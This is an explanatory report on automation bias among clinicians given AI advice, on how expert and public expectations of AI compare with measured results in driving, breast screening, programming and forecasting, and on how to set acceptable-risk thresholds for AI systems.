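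| Result on the two cases with inaccurate advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses correct | 28% | 17% |
| One correct | 44% | 41% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |

The radiologists therefore diagnosed about half of these cases correctly, and the other doctors about 38%. Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors who got both wrong as "susceptible" to bad advice. But two cases per doctor are too few to identify such people. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right by luck alone, which is close to the actual result. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible, as one would expect if luck played a large part.

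The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnostic accuracy. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a similar mismatch in a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

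Wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice, including advice from colleagues. In practice, though, doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while software can show its answer before they have looked.

### Who gains from AI overall

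Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no sign that experienced radiologists benefit more from AI than less experienced ones. A greater benefit might be expected if experienced doctors are less likely to follow wrong advice. In the experiment they analysed, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system, estimating from 0 to 100 the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or fluid in the lungs. Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the distance between this estimate and a reference probability, and the benefit of AI as the reduction in that error.

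Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI assistance. The researchers also combined all three to predict who would gain more. Average error fell by 0.070 points in the group they expected to gain more and by 0.091 points in the group they expected to gain less. Both reductions are too small to distinguish from no benefit.

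The AI's own accuracy was a better guide to whether it helped:

| Distance between the AI's estimate and the reference | Average change in the radiologists' error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points larger |

The radiologists' training on this AI system included examples of its predictions, but its mistakes still misled them. The largest errors were rare, with 371 estimates in the bottom row and 176,130 in the top row.

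In this experiment, the AI's overestimates of disease did more harm than underestimates of the same size, whereas in the eye-tracking study the cancers it missed misled readers. The displays may partly explain the difference, since the chest radiologists saw a probability for every finding, while the mammogram readers saw nothing where the AI had missed a cancer. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these figures, because the true probability of disease and the radiologist's own estimate can both vary with the AI's error.

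Experience can reduce over-reliance without raising the overall benefit of AI if experienced doctors resist right advice as well as wrong advice. They may also have less to gain from an AI that mostly confirms what they can already see. However, Yu and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the weakest doctors gain the most. A radiologist who happens to misread a case will probably do better on a second reading of it, with or without AI. If a study uses the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, some of that recovery will therefore look like an effect of the AI. Measuring the two on separate cases removed most of the apparent link between lower skill and larger gains.

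Computer aids can make the best mammogram readers worse at finding difficult cancers. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, summarises an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older form of computer-aided detection. On 45 relatively easy cancers, most of which the software detected, it raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points. On 15 difficult cancers, it lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 points, though this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 3 to 26 points. Those six could find cancers that most others missed, so their sensitivity had further to fall when the software failed to mark those cancers.

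*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gives a more favourable picture of experience. In this study of ear infections, doctors and medical students used simulated AI advice that was right 86% of the time, and the most experienced doctors were the most accurate with it. The students were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when it was right. The least experienced doctors came second on both. Both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad, and a warning to trust AI less would not have solved that.

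### Doctors trained to use AI

Training in AI might help people spot its wrong answers where experience in the task does not, but the previous section's experiments gave little reason to expect this of general knowledge of AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

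The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for physicians with error-free recommendations and 76.1% for those with flawed ones.

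These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm on the other three, the difference on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. Gaube and colleagues had suggested that showing advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. In this trial, wrong recommendations did considerable damage even though the physicians could ignore them.

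Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all the participants had taken it. No group worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether the physicians who saw flawed advice would have scored higher or lower on their own.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same researchers (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored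 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points.

This is encouraging, but the cues did more than remind physicians to pay attention. They also gave new evidence about the case, because a red light meant that other models had flagged the recommendation as doubtful. The approach therefore depends on those models detecting the error, and they may detect a mistake that a researcher has planted in a sound answer more easily than one that language models tend to share. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

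### Rejecting good advice

Some professionals make the opposite mistake and stick with a wrong answer when the AI is right. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues changed a wrong answer to a right one in only about one in ten of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which the preference for algorithmic over human advice weakened among people with high expertise in the subject. A natural explanation is that experts are confident in their own judgment.

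Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone outscored physicians both with and without access to it. The physicians with access would probably have scored higher if they had deferred to the model more. Some may have rejected its good answers, and others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them.

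Nobody has yet explained why one group of professionals defers to AI too much and another too little. The difficulty of the cases and whether people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may each explain part of the difference. The two errors need opposite safeguards. A hospital that urges its doctors to be sceptical of AI could lead someone like User C, who overrode 270 correct answers in the earlier example, to override even more.

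### Human review as a safeguard

Many plans for using AI safely depend on a professional who checks its output and can override it. These plans can overestimate that protection if they assume the professional will review an AI's answers as well as they would judge the same cases alone. Suppose an AI misses 100 cancers and human readers then examine those mammograms. At the unaided rate in the study by Taib and colleagues, the readers would find 71 of the cancers and miss 29. At the rate with AI, they would find 39 and miss 61. These exact figures would not apply in a clinic, because the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, far more than a useful product should. But any safety estimate that multiplies the AI's miss rate by the reader's unaided miss rate assumes that the AI does not influence the reader, which was far from true in this study.

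Over-reliance on AI affects experienced clinicians as well as beginners. Juniors do seem to need more protection, but having a senior colleague review their work may not be enough, because that colleague may see the same AI output and accept the same mistake. Training has not solved the problem either. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes second-year medical students who had attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations but still could not tell its helpful influence on their diagnoses from its harmful influence. Practice with the known mistakes of a particular system may work better than general teaching about AI, but testing this would require a trial that compares trained and untrained staff.

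Changes to the work itself may be more effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Software that accepts the AI's answer with one click but requires a written explanation for an override could therefore encourage over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. Parasuraman and Manzey's account, by contrast, predicts that a heavy workload encourages over-reliance.

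Showing more information also has drawbacks. Taib and colleagues found that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Setting the system to mark more areas would catch more cancers but slow down the people who check the marks. In Pesapane's study, the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36% to 18% when they saw coloured heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. But they always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

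Pesapane also recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, but his study gives only weak support for this. When radiologists saw wrong advice before making a decision, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they had already read the mammogram, they still abandoned a correct first impression for the AI's wrong answer in 34%. A first opinion also helps show what the AI changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the doctor's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

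Such records should include what doctors do as well as what they conclude. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes radiology residents who read mammograms with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they graded the mammogram correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI's error. Someone auditing only the grades would have concluded that the residents had resisted the bad advice in those cases.

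How often reviewers override an AI is easy to record but hard to interpret. If they override 1% of its answers, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A hospital can distinguish these possibilities by following patients until the right answer becomes clear, or by occasionally inserting cases with known answers. It could then measure separately how many wrong answers its staff catch and how many right ones they override.

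Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk AI systems should be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. A company or hospital that wants to know whether its human oversight works would need to measure how many of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch under their normal workload and on their usual screens.

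## Comparing each group's confidence with measured results

Driverless taxis, AI-supported breast screening and AI programming tools have now been in use long enough for researchers to measure how well they work. The results make it possible to check whether experts or the public had more accurate expectations.

McClain and colleagues asked in 2024 how AI "today" compared with people, so the fair test of those answers is the evidence available in 2024. Later results can show whether a view has held up, but not whether it was reasonable at the time. Someone who said in 2024 that AI would diagnose illness worse than a doctor may have been right then, even if AI has since overtaken doctors.

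The survey percentages also show what share of people gave each answer, not how sure they were. The share of experts who said that AI would drive better than people was 51%, but it could have been 100% if every expert had been 60% sure that it would. The results can therefore show whether a group's most common answer was right, but not whether its members were too confident.

### Driving

Much of the evidence available in 2024 came from Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined the 7.14 million miles the taxis had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of October 2023. The taxis were in 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 20, a difference far too large to be chance.

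Serious injuries are much rarer. At the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers (0.21 serious crashes per million miles), people would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have proved little. Experts who answered "better" in 2024 therefore had good evidence about injuries in three cities, but very little about the worst crashes or about other places. This evidence favored "better", the answer given by 51% of experts, while 26% said "worse". Among the public, 19% said "better" and 37% said "worse".

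The experts' view has held up since then. By June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 38 times as far as in the earlier study, and had added Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
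| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. All these figures include crashes regardless of fault.

To estimate the human rates, Waymo's researchers take police records and mileage from the counties where the taxis operate, then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. They also raise the injury crash rate for human drivers, because the US road-safety regulator estimates that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and the taxis' rate would still be 74% lower.

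Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it takes its crash data from reports it must file with the regulator, and it publishes the data so other researchers can repeat the analysis. Its methods have also passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

The size of the advantage depends on the place and the kind of crash. The taxis had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers had more of them in San Francisco (6.71 per million miles, against 2.49 in Los Angeles). Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than with human drivers, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% rarer and made up almost half of the taxis' injury crashes.

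Waymo's record covers only its own taxis in five urban areas with little snow. The human crash rates leave out freeways and count drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. A careful driver in a snowy town could therefore accept these figures and still doubt that AI would drive better than they do. But "better" was the right answer for the average driver on the streets where the taxis run.

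### Medical diagnosis

The evidence on diagnosis was less clear in 2024. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that year, a language model working alone outscored physicians, but the trial used written cases rather than patients. Experts leaned towards "better" by 41% to 31% and the public towards "worse" by 33% to 26%, and neither view was unreasonable at the time.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, provides stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

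| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. The trial mainly aimed to check that AI did not increase their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

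Sensitivity improved by more than chance would easily explain. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, calculated from the figures in the table, which matches the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

AI helped find about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the next two years. Finding them early may have spared some women more serious disease, but some of the cancers may never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

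These results are compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists found fewer of the cancers that AI had missed when they used it. That experiment deliberately included many AI errors. MASAI measured the overall effect in ordinary screening, where any harm from such errors was smaller than the benefit of the cancers that AI helped to find.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it cannot show whether AI diagnoses better than a doctor. It is more relevant to the survey's 20-year forecasts, in which 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to be good for medical care. The trial supports the experts' optimism, although one trial in one kind of screening cannot settle such a broad question.

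### Writing software

Experts have also been badly wrong about AI in a field they know well. Between February and June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for.

METR (2026) reports that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 38%, economists had predicted 39%, and the programmers had predicted 24%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

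The economists' forecast was almost identical to that of the machine-learning experts, so knowledge of AI neither caused nor prevented the mistake. METR did not ask the public, who might have made the same mistake, so the trial cannot show whether AI experts or the public had better expectations. But it shows that AI experts can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. This time, ten of the original programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster. The margins of error were wide (from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second), so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

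METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have discouraged more people from taking part.

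METR believes the true benefit was larger than it measured. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models speed programmers up, unlike those of early 2025. The experts' forecast was wrong for the tools METR first tested, but it may have become more accurate as the tools improved.

Asking programmers how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but the first trial showed how misleading their answers can be. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes that would have taken days by hand. This appears to save a lot of time, but it adds little value if the researcher would otherwise have managed without the chart.

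### Elections

Far more people in both groups expected AI to harm elections than to help them, so measured results are unlikely to support one group's view over the other's. The harm is also difficult to measure.

A chatbot's wrong answer about how to vote could stop someone from voting, but researchers would have to follow up with the people who received such answers to show that this had happened. They would also need to know how often search engines, friends and relatives give wrong answers, since people might have asked them instead. This research would still address only part of the survey question, because AI could also affect elections through fake videos or political advertising.

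### Forecasts that researchers can score

Forecasts that give a probability can be tested more strictly than survey answers. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that makes predictions, defines this score as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

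For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In 2022, experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had given it 2.3%. Their scores are:

- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Both groups did much worse than someone who had said 50%, and the experts did slightly better than the superforecasters. But if AI had failed, the experts would have scored about 0.007 and the superforecasters about 0.0005, so the superforecasters would have done better. Researchers can learn little about who forecasts better from a single event, so they need many.

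These forecasts come from a tournament with 169 participants, which its organisers describe in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. When that analysis was written, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

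This is the clearest evidence that experts predict better than the public, but knowledge of AI may not be the reason. Most of the topics had nothing to do with AI, and superforecasters did as well as experts without specialising in any of them. Practice at forecasting, or more effort, could explain much of the gap between these groups and the public. Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that existing trends would continue.

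In forecasts about AI itself, the experts' main mistake was underestimating its progress. On average, they had given a 24.6% probability to the results AI achieved on the Olympiad and three standard tests of its abilities, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both groups also underestimated AI's progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

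Experts have continued to underestimate AI's performance on some tests. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Other forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

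Experts therefore underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how much it would help METR's programmers. Both mistakes are possible because a model can solve hard problems by itself and still slow down someone who knows their own code well. Experts can be too optimistic about other technologies too. In the tournament, climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

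### Experts' and the public's forecasts of AI

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put the same questions about AI to 339 experts, to superforecasters and to members of the public. The experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, so they are a broader group than AI experts alone. On most questions, the experts expected faster progress than the public did. The table shows median forecasts.

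| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |

The driverless share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. It is too early to score these forecasts, but the experts' may prove the least accurate for 2027. One panel member projected from the growth of Waymo's fleet that the company would provide about 1.4% of trips by January 2028, but expected other companies, especially Tesla, to raise the total. Experts could be right about how well AI drives but wrong about how soon most people will ride in it. Even if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, they can spread slowly because companies also need permits, factories and customers.

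The public may be worse than experts at predicting how well AI will do on tests. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems on a very hard mathematics test by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts have underestimated progress on other tests, and if they have done so here too, the public's forecast will be less accurate than theirs. But the public gave a slightly higher chance than experts did (26% compared with 23%) to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030.

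Experts have also revised their views more than the public has. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from mid-2025 and from April and May 2026. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public widened. Nobody will know until 2040 whose revisions were right.

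### Parole, hiring and loans

Decisions about people are harder to score than driving because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Suppose a bank employee and an AI system each approve 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 500 of those applicants are the same. To find out who chose better, the bank must compare the 100 people whom only the employee approved with the 100 whom only the AI approved. If the employee makes the final decision, the second group never gets a loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid it. Similarly, employers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed, and parole boards don't see what prisoners denied parole would have done if released.

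A bank could solve this problem by lending to a random sample of the applicants on whom the employee and the AI disagree. A parole board would find it hard to justify releasing prisoners at random. Even complete data would show only whether people or the AI predict better. People who worry about bias might still object to an accurate system if its mistakes mostly affected one group.

| Use | Whose view was closer to the results | Strength of the evidence | What remains unmeasured |
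|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Experts | Strong for one company's taxis in five US urban areas | Snow, freeways, and comparison with sober, attentive drivers |
| Medical diagnosis | Experts on AI's benefit to medical care, unclear on whether AI diagnoses better than doctors | Strong for AI-supported breast screening, weak for AI working alone | How AI working alone affects real patients |
| Writing software | Experts were wrong about early 2025, and nobody asked the public | Moderate for the first slowdown, weak for the later speed-up | How much current tools help |
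| Elections | Unknown, as both groups leaned towards harm | Too little to compare the groups | Whether AI's errors affect who votes, or how |
| Parole, hiring and loans | Unknown | Too little to compare the groups | What would have happened to people who were turned down |

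## Who should decide when an AI system is good enough to use

Two people who accept the same crash figures for driverless taxis can still disagree about when the taxis are safe enough to use. One may welcome them as soon as they do less harm than human drivers, while the other wants them to do no more than a fifth as much. More crash data will not necessarily resolve this disagreement.

### Facts and values in a threshold

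A simple rule separates the factual part of a threshold from the part that depends on values. Let r be the harm an AI system causes divided by the harm people cause when they do the same job. Let w be the extra weight someone gives to harm done by a machine, so that w = 2 means one injury caused by a machine counts as much as two caused by people. That person should want the system in use if:

w × r < 1

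Three people might apply the rule to the same system like this:

| What the person believes r to be | The person's w | w × r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | Use the system |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | Refuse it |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | Refuse it |

A pollster who asked the three people whether they supported the system would record one yes and two noes, but would not learn that the two people said no for different reasons. Good evidence that r is 0.4 would persuade the person who thought it was 0.6 to support the system, but not the person with w = 4, who already believes r is 0.4.

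Estimating r takes expertise, because it requires comparable records of the harm done by the AI and by people, adjusted for differences in where and when each of them worked. Choosing w is a value judgement, and knowing how machine learning works does not make someone better qualified to make it. Experts can, however, calculate how much more harm a choice of w would lead to. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths and an AI would cause 40, a person with w = 4 would keep the human drivers and accept 60 more deaths.

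The rule leaves out benefits other than reduced harm, such as cheaper rides or faster diagnoses, and because r is an average, it can hide who gets hurt. A hospital would also have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer before it could calculate r.

### Acceptable risk before AI

The idea that a society can tolerate some risks and refuse others of the same size long predates driverless cars. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept by looking at the risks they already lived with. His method, called revealed preference, assumes that society has found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through trial and error.

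According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial could carry eight times the risk. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. On that view, w should depend heavily on who faces the risk, because a passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi but a cyclist riding beside it has not chosen the risk.

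People have not necessarily agreed to existing levels of risk, which may also reflect weak regulation or a lack of alternatives. In their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly what they would accept, a method called expressed preference. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. They told participants that a risk is acceptable when the added safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. Participants then said how many times safer each of 30 activities would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable.

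The table gives the average answers for six of the activities. Half of the participants first rated each activity's risks, and the other half first rated its benefits. A figure below 1 means that participants thought the activity could be riskier than it was and still be acceptable.

| Activity | Times safer it should be: people who first rated risks | Times safer it should be: people who first rated benefits |
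|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Surgery | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Handguns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Individual figures are unreliable in a sample this small, and oddly, people who found the risk from handguns about right wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. The result for motor vehicles still matters for AI, because most proposals for driverless cars take the average human driver as the standard, and these participants thought human driving was far too dangerous.

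Slovic and colleagues also found that experts and lay people use the word "risk" differently. Experts' ratings closely follow the number of deaths a hazard causes each year. Lay people can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings also reflect other concerns, such as whether a hazard could kill many people at once or threaten future generations. Two groups could therefore agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about the risk. In the rule's terms, they would agree on r and differ over w.

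### How much evidence is enough

Nobody knows r exactly, so whoever sets a threshold must also decide how sure to be. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision is partly ethical. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs stronger support than a claim that would hurt nobody if it were false. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

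Suppose tests of an AI system indicate an 80% chance that r is below 0.5. A person with w = 2 wants the system if r is below 0.5 and not otherwise. Statisticians can calculate that chance, but they cannot calculate from the data alone whether it is high enough, because that depends on whether approving a harmful system would be worse than delaying a useful one.

One reply to Rudner is that scientists could report the probability and let somebody else decide. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values enter before that point, when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. A wrong choice at any of these stages can harm people outside science. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In a later formulation, which *Inductive Risk* quotes, she says scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences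 of error and set burdens of proof to match.

Waymo's crash figures illustrate Douglas's point. Waymo's researchers adjust the human crash rate for unreported crashes, which makes r about 0.18. Without the adjustment, r is about 0.26. For someone with w = 4.5, r × w is 0.81 with the adjustment and 1.17 without it, so whether the taxis pass depends on this technical choice. The adjustment is reasonable, but a researcher who thought it much worse to overstate the taxis' safety than to understate it could also reasonably leave it out.

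### What people demand of driverless cars

Researchers have measured what the public considers safe enough more carefully for driverless cars than for any other use of AI. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether each of a range of traffic risks was acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Half answered about human-driven vehicles and half about self-driving ones.

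Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline for each kind of vehicle. The curves show, for example, the risk that half the people would accept from human drivers and the risk that half would accept from self-driving cars. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of w. Participants wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

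In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent added 549 people from South Korea and compared different kinds of harm. The table shows how many times safer than human drivers self-driving cars had to be.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These ratios compare the risk people would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they said they would accept from human drivers, which is much lower than the actual risk. Half of the South Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers and about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. The actual risk on South Korean roads was about 1 in 12,000, so self-driving cars would have to be 38 times safer than the roads actually were before half of the participants accepted them. In China, they would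 have to be 376 times safer.

Depending on the comparison, people therefore appear to demand that machines be about 5 times as safe or several hundred times as safe. The smaller figure is the better estimate of w because it includes only the extra safety that people want from machines, while the larger one also includes their dissatisfaction with road deaths in general. Most of them presumably still travel by road, so people can call a risk unacceptable in a survey and still take it. Measured by injury crashes, Waymo's taxis are already more than five times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the smaller demand but not the larger.

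In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Of those asked about self-driving cars, only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

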